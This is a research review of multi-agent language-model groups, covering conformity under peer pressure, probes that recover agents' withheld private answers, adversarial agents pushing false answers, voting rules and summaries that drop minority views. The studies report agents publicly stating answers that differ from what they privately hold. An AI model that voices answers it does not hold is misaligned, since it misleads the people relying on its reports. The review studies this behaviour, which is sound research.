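In three of the four models, agents that repeated the wrong answer still clearly represented their original premise, but giving in weakened that representation. Compared with the same questions when peers agreed with the agent, the score was 89% as high for Qwen3.5-4B, 52% for Qwen3.6-27B, 28% for Gemma and 6% for Llama. The scores also depend on the cutoff. With a top 10 instead of a top 100, only Qwen3.5-4B scored above zero, at 0.12.

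In the main test, the agent's earlier answer was still in the transcript, so a model could have worked back from Madrid to Spain. The researchers replaced that answer with a note that the agent had submitted one. The premise was still detectable in all four models, including Llama, so a model can derive it from the question alone. Hiding the answer also changed how often agents gave in. Qwen3.5-4B went from the most resistant model to the least, which fits the strong tendency to repeat a previous verdict that Sachdeva and van Nuenen found in moral debates. This shift also removes the apparent pattern in the first two columns, where models that gave in more retained less.

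A score near zero does not show that an agent changed its view. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer regardless of what they believed, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other three models, although nobody had tried to persuade them. Llama's score of 0.03 therefore does not show whether Llama changed its view or only its statement.

A high score does not by itself show that an agent still dissents, because any model that processes a question about the Sagrada Familia may well represent Spain, even if it has come to accept a wrong capital. To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou artificially strengthened its signal in agents that had given in. At the most effective setting, this made the original answer the most likely output in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for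 an unrelated premise. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. The test therefore provides some evidence that agents kept a usable version of the view they had stopped stating, but only for the two Qwen models.

The experiment used small open models and facts they already knew, which made up only 3% to 9% of the question set for each model. Values differ from these facts because a model has to draw on its persona or training to recompute a Bulgarian position on Ukraine's admission to the European Union, whereas it can recompute that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain each time it reads the question.

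### Whose view remains?

The closest test of models' internal activity on moral and political questions involves one user rather than a group of peers. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) made six models choose sides on 220 contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income should replace means-tested welfare. In separate conversations, a user leaned towards one side and asked for help thinking it through. On public policy, Ministral 14B followed the user's lean almost perfectly. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, still identified the side the model had chosen with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

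That signal could also change the output. Pushing the internal activity of Qwen3.8-27B against the model's own side moved its average reply from +1.29 to −1.76 on a scale from −4 to +4, where positive scores favor that side. The same push changed little when the prompt asked for an argument for an assigned position. A persona agent told to defend an opinion resembles this second case, in which the model's own side is detectable but barely affects the text.

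Whose opinion the probe recovers matters for diversity. Pradhan and colleagues measured the backbone's own choice. If five agents share a backbone and each states a different persona's opinion in place of that choice, a probe might find the same opinion in all five. The agents' public statements would then be more varied than the opinions the probe finds.

Research on role-play gives some reason to expect this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to act as historical figures such as Darwin. The model passed every identity check, but truth probes found little change in how it represented outdated claims, such as the claim that light travels through an ether. Role-play did have some effect. It lowered the truth scores of false claims, but by less when the character would have believed them than when the character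 would have rejected them. These probes track factual truth, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on a persona's values during a debate. Without that test, a readout from a persona agent could reflect the persona's original opinion, the backbone's, or some of both.

### When agents agree more than they state

Private answers can also be *less* varied than public ones. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while up to three adversarial agents repeated the same false answer. After each round, the researchers questioned the other agents privately. With three adversaries, these agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. Most agents that had privately adopted the false answer either ignored the claim in the chat or hedged. The study tested six models, including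 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B.

The private question asked agents to draw on the discussion, so they might just have been summarizing it. But when the researchers asked for the agents' own view at the end, 53% still gave the false answer, compared with 59% under the original wording. Anyone reading the transcript would have overestimated how much disagreement remained.

Huang and colleagues note a similar pattern in people, among whom majorities mostly produce public compliance, while a persistent minority changes private judgments more than public behavior. Their three adversaries were a minority in a group of ten, whereas the peers in *Silent Dissent* were unanimous. The format may also contribute, because an open chat does not require anyone to state an answer. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because agents that privately held the true answer rejected the false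 one in 62% of their turns, while agents that privately held the false answer endorsed it in only 34%.

There is some evidence of private convergence on value questions too. Fadel and colleagues had agents declare positions that the other agents could not see, and these also converged more in groups than in the solo control. Public compliance alone would not produce that result, although the agents did read their own earlier public texts, which may have influenced their private declarations.

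### What to measure

Post-interaction diversity can therefore have two values, one for stated answers and one for private answers. Suppose five agents all publicly favor admitting Ukraine, but two oppose it when asked alone, as in Baltaji and colleagues' private interviews. The entropy is 0 bits for the stated answers and 0.97 bits for the private ones. A study that reports only the entropy of stated answers understates the differences that remain. In Huang and colleagues' discussions, it would often overstate them.

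A view can be missing from a transcript because the agent holding it never got a turn, and that silence is evidence of neither compliance nor acceptance. In *Think-Before-Speak*, Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a town hall meeting on climate policy and recorded each agent's willingness to speak. Once an agent was willing, the rules for allocating turns largely determined whether it spoke.

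Hidden disagreement does not affect a vote that counts statements, and agents do not readily voice it on their own. YS added a message in which an agent voiced serious concerns and asked whether it was alone. This raised public opposition by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o and in at most 26% for each of the other seven models. Announcing that 80% of the group privately opposed the policy had this effect in only 25% of scenarios for GPT-4o and in none for Kimi-K2.7.

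Asking agents for their private answers helps only if those differ from their public ones. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* recorded both in every round of a task in which agents had to pool clues to find the correct answer. When the researchers made agents always state their private answer, the gain from discussion rose for GPT-4o mini, whose private and public answers had diverged, but not for three other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose answers already matched. Models that reasoned before answering withheld dissent less often, but when they stated the majority's answer, they were more likely to give it in private too. For such models, asking for private answers would recover little of the original disagreement.

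## What do votes and summaries do to the views that remain?

A vote or a summary can leave out a view that some agents still hold. On a single yes-or-no decision, this loss is unavoidable because only one answer can win. But when a group picks several projects at once, or a model summarizes the group's views, how much is lost depends on the voting rule or the summarizer.

### The same ballots under different rules

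Suppose five agents are choosing among public projects of equal cost, and the budget covers five projects. Three agents approve projects A to E, and the other two approve F to J. If the group funds the projects with the most approvals, it funds A to E, and two of the five agents get nothing they approved.

Proportional approval voting (PAV) gives a project less weight if its supporters already have others. Each agent contributes 1 point for the first funded project it approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. If $A_i$ is the set of projects that agent $i$ approves, a funded set $W$ scores

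$$\mathrm{PAV}(W)=\sum_i\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{|A_i\cap W|}\right)$$

where an agent with no funded project contributes 0. The set with the highest score wins.

| Funded from A–E | Funded from F–J | Total approvals | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 6.85 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 8.17 |
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 7.17 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 4.57 |

PAV funds three projects from the first set and two from the second, matching the agents' 3–2 split. If we label each funded project by the camp that supports it, the output has an entropy of 0.97 bits, the same as the agents, compared with 0 bits when the group counts approvals. But the funded projects receive fewer approvals in total, 13 instead of 15.

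The method of equal shares reaches the same result. It gives each agent a fifth of the budget, which is the price of one project, and each agent can spend its share only on projects it approves. The three agents split the cost of A, B and C and have nothing left. The other two split the cost of F and G.

Neither rule can help if all five agents approve A to E. Proportional rules also need several winners. If there is money for only one project, PAV is the same as counting approvals, and the minority can get its share only over a series of decisions.

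### Majority answers that no agent gave

Majority votes on linked questions can produce a set of answers that nobody holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a court case devised by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. By law, a defendant is liable only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
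|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's answers, taken together, violate it and match no single judge's answers. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It could also arise if agents voted separately on whether Ukraine meets the European Union's standards, whether the Union can afford to admit it, and whether to admit it.

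The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on only the first two questions and deriving the verdict from the results, or by voting on only the verdict. The defendant is liable under the first procedure and not liable under the second, even though the judges' opinions are the same.

No rule escapes the problem entirely. According to a theorem by Dietrich and List, when the questions are sufficiently connected, only one kind of rule satisfies all of the following conditions:

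- It accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It always returns a complete and consistent set of answers.
- It decides each question using only the judgments on that question.
- It keeps every judgment on which all members agree.

That rule is a dictatorship, which copies the same member's answers every time. A multi-agent system that used it would run several agents and report only one agent's answers. The usual solution is to drop the third condition, as the court does when it derives its verdict from the other two answers.

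A diversity score calculated one question at a time will miss the dilemma, since two of the three judges support each majority answer. Similarly, if five national agents answered a long survey by majority vote, the resulting profile could fit none of the five countries, even if each answer looked representative.

### When agents vote on a budget

Xu and colleagues tested whether agents with more diverse survey answers also vote for a wider range of projects. They used participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money, to compare the most and the least diverse groups from their search over countries. The 13 projects included safety cameras, a religious heritage festival and support centers for immigrants. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and approved four projects. Twenty repetitions produced 400 approvals per group.

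The less diverse group concentrated its approvals on a few projects, while the more diverse group spread them much more widely. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern. But the two groups consist of different countries, so the particular cultures, rather than their diversity, could explain the result. Xu and colleagues call the result descriptive rather than causal. A stricter test would keep the same five countries and vary the diversity of their agents, for example by changing the backbones.

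Another limit is that the experiment counts approvals without choosing winners. If a city funded the four most popular projects, each group would get four projects, however widely it had spread its votes. The result therefore shows that compositional diversity carries over into the ballots, but not how much carries over into the budget. It also does not show how interaction affects such decisions, because the agents voted independently.

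*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared the votes of 180 students on 24 projects in Zurich with the votes of 180 agents on the same list. The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo or LLaMA-2 70B, both from 2023. Without personas, the GPT-4 agents strongly favored transport projects, especially for cycling, and the students did not. Adding up the 180 votes did not correct this, because voting cancels out errors only when voters err in different directions.

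Giving the GPT-4 agents personas based on the students' stated interests raised the rank correlation between the agents' vote totals and the students' from 0.39 to 0.54. Yang and colleagues also tested raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5, which makes the model's output more random. The average distance between two agents' ballots rose from 0.44 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the correlation with the students' totals fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37. The extra variety therefore brought the outcome no closer to what the students wanted.

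Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, conclude, more hopefully, that fair voting rules withstand the biases of language model voters. They simulated voters in US national elections and in a 2023 participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, using six language models that included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B. They then measured how often an agent's ballot put a pair of options in the same order as the real voter's ballot. The ballots matched 84.5% of the time in the US elections but only 5.7% of the time in the actual Aarau vote, which had a long list of projects.

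Despite these poor individual matches, the winning projects were much closer to the real ones. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, the outcomes matched by 69.9% on average, 31.6% higher than when the most popular projects won. Part of this advantage arises because equal shares funds more projects. When the number of winners was the same, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

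A proportional rule can thus produce roughly the right winners from mostly wrong ballots, but the agents' ballots may contribute little to that result. Equal shares tends to fund cheap projects that need few supporters, and Majumdar and colleagues found that 84% of the winners stayed the same when 80% of voters abstained. A rule that picks most of the same winners without four fifths of the voters will also do so when many of their ballots are imitated badly. Replacing the missing ballots with random ones would show how much the agents contribute.

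Yang and colleagues compared the ranking of all projects by vote totals, which immediately shows a shared leaning. Majumdar and colleagues compared winners, and a proportional rule limits how much of the budget a majority with the same leaning can take, but it offers no such protection if every agent shares the leaning.

### What summaries leave out

A summary can include more than one answer, but it can still omit some. The largest test comes from *DeliberationBank*, a dataset introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). It contains 3,000 opinions written by people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Language models summarized these opinions, and other people made 4,500 judgments of the summaries. Each judge wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it, along with the summary's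 informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policy.

The researchers trained a small model on these judgments and used it to score 18 summarizing models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall scores ranged only from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The first definition covers people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The second covers texts that are unusual within their group. For this, the tariff opinions were grouped by stance (positive, negative or neutral) and the AI opinions by eight topics. A program then converted each text into a list of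 numbers that represents its meaning and selected the 10% of texts in each group that were furthest from their neighbors.

| Definition of minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| The writer believes most Americans disagree | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| The text is unusual within its group | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

The gap is how much worse the summaries represented minority opinions than the rest. When the researchers replaced the unusual texts with a random group of the same size, the gap was at most 0.002, so group size does not explain the difference. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale that the human judges used, and is slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 summarizers.

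The groups identified by the two definitions overlap by less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority wrote only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, as many others had. Another person argued that tariffs were useful because they restarted conversations about race, but did not feel in the minority.

Neither definition identifies the people who hold the less common stance. If 30% of respondents oppose tariffs, an opponent with common reasons counts as a minority only if they feel outnumbered. The results show that summaries underrepresent people who feel outnumbered and people with rare arguments, but they don't show what happens to two dissenters among five agents.

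The trained judge could also cause some of the gap. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), though the best general-purpose model tested reached only about 0.20. If the judge gives low scores to hesitant or unusual texts whatever the summary contains, the gap would appear even with a perfect summarizer. Asking people from both groups to rate the same summaries would show whether this is happening.

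### Choosing statements instead of rewriting them

One alternative is to publish a few of the original opinions, which can be chosen with the voting rules above by treating opinions as projects. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several such rules on American discussions about the right to protest. They counted a participant as unrepresented if the participant approved none of the selected opinions.

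On the two most divisive questions, selecting the most popular opinions left about as many people unrepresented as selecting at random, or more. Popular opinions often appeal to the same people, so adding the second and third represents few additional people. Rules that guarantee representation gave the best results for very short lists. The basic guarantee is *justified representation*. When $n$ people choose $k$ opinions, any group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve the same opinion must include someone who approves an opinion on the final list. In the example with five agents and five projects, funding only A to E violates this, because the two agents who approve F approve none of the funded projects.

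The platform had used a model to infer most of the votes, because participants rarely read hundreds of opinions. Hafid and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a British citizens' assembly, where participants cast every vote themselves.

### Statements written to win agreement

Evidence from human participants suggests that AI-written consensus statements tend not to drop minority views. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how one such system, the Habermas Machine, works. A language model drafts many candidate statements from the participants' opinions. A second model, trained on people's earlier rankings, predicts how much each participant would like each draft, and the participants rank the best four. They then critique the winner, and the system revises it.

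*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the British sample had 5,734 people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. Accommodating dissenters helps a system that needs everyone's approval, and the critiques give dissenters a second chance to be heard.

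People may accept a statement because it is vague enough to offend nobody, so a high approval rate does not prove that it preserves anyone's position. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* similarly concludes from criticism of the system that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a statement uses their contributions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* points out that designers could change the prompt to make the same system highlight areas of disagreement instead.

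Agents could replace the participants, but protecting minorities would then depend on agents writing critiques that defend their own positions. Agents that have already moved towards the majority would have nothing to correct.

### Combining opinions before writing

A summarizing model normally decides which views matter while it writes. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) separate deciding from writing and test the approach on professional film reviews. For about 40% of the films in their data, critics directly disagreed on at least one aspect.

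A language model first reduces each review to positive or negative opinions on seven aspects, such as plot, pacing and performances. A mathematical procedure called belief merging then combines these lists. It considers every possible overall description $\omega$ of the film and measures its distance from each critic's list $K_i$, which is essentially the number of aspects on which they disagree. It keeps the description with the smallest combined distance:

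$$\omega^*=\arg\min_{\omega}\, f\big(d(\omega,K_1),\dots,d(\omega,K_n)\big)$$

If several descriptions tie, the procedure averages them. Only then does a language model turn the result into prose.

In the court case, four sets of answers are consistent with the law. If $f$ adds up the distances, each judge's own set has a total distance of 4, and the fourth set, which answers no to every question, has a total of 5. Averaging the three tied sets gives two thirds support for each of the first two questions and one third for liability. This average shows the disagreement, but the court would still need a verdict.

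The merged description depends heavily on the function $f$. Suppose two critics praise both the plot and the pacing of a film, and a third pans both. If $f$ is the sum, the closest description praises both, and the third critic's view is lost, as it would be in a majority vote. If $f$ is the largest single distance, the closest descriptions praise one aspect and pan the other, and their average is "mixed" on both, so one critic counts as much as two. With independent aspects and a simple sum, merging is the same as majority voting except when there is a tie, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative.

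GPT-4.1 scored each method's summaries from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for how clearly the summaries showed disagreement. In direct fusion, the model reads all the reviews and combines them itself.

| Summarizing model | Direct fusion | Merging first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

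Merging the extracted opinions raised the two Llama models' scores, made little difference to the Qwen models' scores and lowered GPT-5's. Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that structured aggregation can substitute for a more capable model. But a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, had extracted the opinions, so the small models did not have to read the reviews themselves. Some of the Llama models' direct summaries were also incomplete or garbled, which lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to minority views. Giving the small models the extracted opinions without merging them would show how much merging itself adds.

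Applying this method to values would also require a list of aspects in advance. Film reviewers mostly discuss the same few things, but a list for the tariff question would probably omit conversations about race. The method would then lose the unusual arguments that ordinary summaries already underrepresent.

### Do the findings apply to agents' debates?

All of these studies of summaries use texts written by people. A summary of a debate among five agents might be more likely to keep minority views, because there are far fewer views to cover and agents usually state their positions plainly. But a transcript also contains concessions, repetition and job titles, any of which could change how much weight the summarizer gives a view, including a minority one.

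The few direct tests concern questions with correct answers. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examined systems in which agents play medical specialists and another step combines their answers. It measured how often this step treated the agents' statements as established facts without checking them against the patient's case. In MedAgents, the rate rose from 42.4% in the first round of synthesis to 72.1% in the third. In HealthcareAgent, which combines the answers only once, it was 10.6%.

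The audit found that the combining step favors authority as well as majority views. In one case about a pelvic scan, two specialists still gave answer A in the second round, but the synthesizer followed the agent labeled "Radiology" and reported B. A persona's title can therefore affect which view survives in systems that give their agents different jobs.

Letting a model read the whole debate does not reliably rescue a correct minority. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model read the full log and could overturn the majority's decision. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a debate may expose a mistake or suppress a correct minority, and existing methods cannot distinguish the two.

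Often little dissent remains for a vote or summary to preserve. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct. Their disagreement almost vanished after one round in which they saw one another's verdicts and brief reasons. A test of the summarizer therefore has to start from a transcript that still contains dissent.

No one seems to have tested how summaries of debates about values treat positions that only some of the agents hold. A simple test would be to write debates in which one, two or three of five agents hold a given position to the end, have several models summarize them, and measure how often the position appears in the summaries and how much weight it gets. Swapping the agents' job titles and changing the order of their messages would show whether the summaries depend on the number of supporters or on their titles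 and when they speak.

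## Can interaction produce variety that the agents did not bring?

Interaction can lead agents to an answer that none of them gave at the start, but there is little evidence that it makes a group more varied than the same agents would be without it. A group can agree completely on a new answer, so novelty and diversity need separate measurements.

The best case that interaction adds variety comes from a comparison with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents study and discuss a public question. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gave groups of agents the questions that twelve assemblies had discussed. The human participants' answers moved closer together during an assembly, while the agents' answers moved slightly further apart.

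### Groups that moved slightly apart

Flechtner ran 1,980 groups of five agents, with five groups for each combination of 12 topics, 11 model configurations and three conditions. The models dated from late 2025 and included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In nine configurations, all five agents used the same model, and the other two configurations mixed model families. No agent in these runs had a persona. Each agent rated a list of statements about the topic, typically 20 to 40, and ranked several policies. In two conditions, the agents then discussed the topic for two rounds and answered the same survey again. In the third, they repeated the survey without a discussion.

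Like Xu and colleagues' pairwise score, Flechtner's diversity measure averages the distance over all pairs in a group. But Flechtner first rescales the answers to a common unit and does not divide the distance by its maximum, so the scores grow with the number of items and are not capped at 100. Two agents that differ by one unit on each of 42 items are $\sqrt{42}$, or about 6.5, apart.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
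|---|---|---|---|
| People in the twelve assemblies | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 (−6%) |
| Agents told only to deliberate | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 (+6%) |
| Agents also told how to deliberate well | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 (+4%) |

The agents started with about a third of the human diversity, and even that figure may overstate how much their values differed. There is no reason for the values of five copies of one model to differ when given the same survey, so much of their initial spread is probably leftover randomness, even though Flechtner set the sampling temperature to zero. Groups that mixed model families started at about 9.5, half the human level.

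The exact ratio could change with the unit used for rescaling. If the unit were the standard deviation of people's answers to an item, two people would typically differ by about 1.4 units on each item. A distance of 18.78 over 42 items implies about 2.9, so the rescaling must have used some other unit.

The rise in the agents' diversity is small, and its cause is uncertain. Flechtner gives no margin of error for it and reports changes in diversity only for groups that held a discussion. The groups that repeated the survey without a discussion could serve as the solo control. If their diversity also rose by about 0.3, the discussion added nothing to it.

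### Shared understanding without agreement

Many political scientists judge a discussion not only by how far it brings people together but also by whether it produces *meta-consensus*, a shared understanding of how people's reasons lead to their preferences. For example, an assembly in Fremantle, Australia, discussed whether to replace an old timber bridge. A resident who values the bridge as heritage may want to keep it, while one who puts little weight on heritage may want a new one. They can reach meta-consensus by recognizing that they disagree because they value heritage differently, even if neither changes sides. A common defense of homogenization is that convergence among agents may be a sign of healthy discussion, since people who deliberate also converge, but this defense does not consider whether the agents reached meta-consensus.

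The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures this indirectly. For each pair of participants, it compares two correlations, one between their ratings of the statements ($C$) and one between their rankings of the policies ($P$). With $n_p$ pairs in the group,

$$\mathrm{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{i<j}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

The index is 1 when every pair agrees about policies exactly as much as it agrees about the reasons. Some hypothetical pairs show how it works:

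| Pair | Correlation on statements | Correlation on policies | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents with opposing reasons | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Similar reasons, different policies | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Different reasons, similar policies | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Identical agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Identical agents get a perfect score on the index without discussing anything, so the score alone doesn't show whether a group worked through its differences or never had any. Flechtner therefore reports diversity alongside the index.

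Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, found that the index rose in the vast majority of 19 human forums. In the twelve assemblies that Flechtner used, it rose by 0.099 on average, as participants' reasons and preferences became more consistent. Participants still disagreed nearly as much as before, keeping 94% of their original distance from one another.

The agents' gains were smaller. When agents received detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the index rose by 0.029 more than in groups that only repeated the survey (95% interval −0.004 to 0.076). The effect reached about 0.24 for the Fremantle bridge but was negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. A reader of the transcripts would not have noticed the shortfall, because the agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of how respectful and well justified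 their contributions were, compared with 2.98 for participants in a European deliberative poll.

Another problem with the defense is that people converge only a little. The assemblies' 6% fall in distance is a fall of about 12% in variance, whereas Fadel and colleagues' groups of small models lost 70% to 86% of their variance. The comparison is rough because the assemblies' surveys covered dozens of items, while the agents' debates covered a single stance.

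Even the 6% may not come from discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two online deliberations across 32 countries, with 6,342 people in 2022 and 1,529 in 2023. The organizers randomly assigned some people to a control group that answered both surveys but did not deliberate. The control group's answers consistently converged, while the answers of people who deliberated converged on some questions and diverged on others. Flechtner reports no such control for the assemblies, so part of their convergence could come from answering the same survey twice.

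Deliberation had a more reliable effect on who agreed with whom. Suppose four people start at 1, 4, 6 and 9 on a ten-point scale. If they move to 3, 4, 6 and 7, they converge but keep their order. If they move to 7, 3, 6 and 4 instead, the variance is the same, but the first and last people have changed sides. Goyal and colleagues measured this reshuffling with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same. The correlation was lower among people who deliberated than in the control group on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. The same measure would show whether converging agents change sides or only move towards the middle.

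### Why did these groups spread out when others contracted?

Low starting diversity is one possible explanation. Agents that begin almost alike have little variety to lose, and small random changes push them apart. Suppose each participant moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards the group's average and also changes at random. The expected squared distance between two participants is then

$$D_{\text{after}}^2=(1-a)^2D_{\text{before}}^2+e^2$$

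where $e^2$ is the contribution of the random changes. With $a=0.08$ and $e^2=10.5$, a human assembly falls from 18.78 to 17.58 and a group of agents rises from 6.5 to 6.8. These figures nearly match the real ones. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit two results, so the match is not evidence for the rule. It does show that people and agents could react to discussion in the same way and still move in opposite directions, although Flechtner interprets the result as a reversal of the human dynamic.

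The rule also predicts that groups starting above about 8.3 should contract, so those with mixed model families should fall from 9.5 to about 9.3. Flechtner reports that these mixed groups followed the same pattern as the other agents, which counts against the rule, though a fall of 0.2 would be easy to miss.

A pilot with 60 discussions, covering three topics and two models, comes closer to a test. Flechtner sorted real participants' ratings into five clusters per topic, had a language model describe each cluster's outlook, and gave each of the five agents one of these descriptions as its persona. The starting distance rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. One likely reason is that each cluster got one agent regardless of its size. On Australia's energy future, the three smallest clusters contained only 5 of the 29 participants but accounted for three of the five agents.

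After discussion, the persona agents' agreement on the statements rose by 0.066, close to the rise of 0.077 for people on the same topics. But their agreement on policies barely changed (−0.008), while people's rose by 0.104, and the agents' DRI did not improve. Flechtner concludes that the agents adjusted their values to fit their preferences, but the figures show only that their ratings of the statements came closer together and their rankings of the policies did not.

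The low-diversity explanation predicts that partial convergence for agents that begin far apart. The published results do not include the distance between persona agents after discussion, which would show whether their answers converged overall. The rule above predicts that this distance would fall to about 25.7.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, varied how agents' positions were split at the start of a discussion. In each group, six agents with Korean personas spent three rounds discussing a policy question with two possible positions. With GPT-6-sol, their main model, groups ended with similar splits on six of seven questions whether they had started unanimous for one side, evenly divided or unanimous for the other. Evenly divided groups usually moved to a clear majority. Some groups that started unanimous ended with a majority for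 the opposite position. When that majority was not unanimous, the group had become more varied. In Baltaji and colleagues' unanimous groups, some agents also ended with a different private answer.

But interaction did not necessarily cause these changes. When Jang and colleagues had agents from evenly divided rooms write the same number of turns without seeing one another's messages, the rooms ended with nearly the same average split as after discussion in five of six models. In the discussions, messages from other agents made a difference of only about a third of an agent per room beyond random variation. The final split also tended to favor the side that most personas had chosen in the initial survey. Repeatedly writing about a question seems to have moved the agents toward a leaning the model already had.

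During the debate, the agents also nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. This adds variety even if their positions converge. Agents writing alone justified their views at least as well as agents in a debate, so the added variety may not require other agents either.

Several other differences could explain why Flechtner's groups avoided the contraction seen elsewhere:

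- **Reminders.** Flechtner's second survey showed each agent its earlier answers. Jang and colleagues found that restating an agent's starting position in one line sharply reduced changes of side in all six models. Reminders could explain why groups did not contract, but not why they spread out.
- **Length.** The agents spoke for only two rounds, and much of the loss in Fadel and colleagues' groups built up over ten. No experiment has extended Flechtner's discussions.
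- **Number of items.** Flechtner observed that agents often developed different aspects of a shared position. They may have moved apart on side issues while agreeing on the main one, but this is untested.
- **Instructions.** The detailed prompt told agents not to seek premature consensus. This is a weak explanation, because agents without that instruction spread slightly more.

### Communities that write their own rules

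*On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for new ideas rather than changes in survey answers. Its communities had 4, 10 or 30 agents and ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. The agents' values came from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, in a circle with conflicting values on opposite sides. A model wrote stories about ethical dilemmas, and each agent drew its values from one of these stories. Some communities shared one group of values, others had a balanced mix, and control communities had no assigned values. The agents chatted in pairs for 25 rounds, and then each proposed two rules for its community.

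In the control communities, nearly 90% of the rules were "Rousseauian", meaning they stressed cooperation and the common good. Among agents with assigned values, 80.3% of the rules were Rousseauian and 15.7% were "Lockean", meaning they covered individual rights and fair procedures. If the remaining 4% were all of one type, the entropy of the rule types was 0.86 bits, compared with roughly 0.5 in the control communities.

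Huang, Zhao and colleagues also report that mixed communities had more stable values and wrote more creative rules, but that extreme diversity caused instability. They give no figures for stability or instability. The claim about extreme diversity also fits poorly with their description of the results, in which overall scores rose from communities without values to uniform ones, and rose again to fully mixed ones. Those scores combined qualities such as depth of discussion and quality of rules, so they do not measure variety.

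Limited repetition also makes this evidence suggestive at best. The researchers repeated only "some conditions" with different random seeds and do not state how many times. A single community of 30 agents proposes 60 rules, so a difference of ten percentage points between two such communities amounts to six rules.

The variety in the rules may simply reflect differences that the agents brought with them. Each agent proposed its rules individually, and its values helped to predict their type. Agents that valued power or security, for example, more often proposed rules about hierarchy and order. More repetitions would not show that interaction created the variety, but asking the agents for rules both before and after the 25 rounds of conversation would separate the two explanations.

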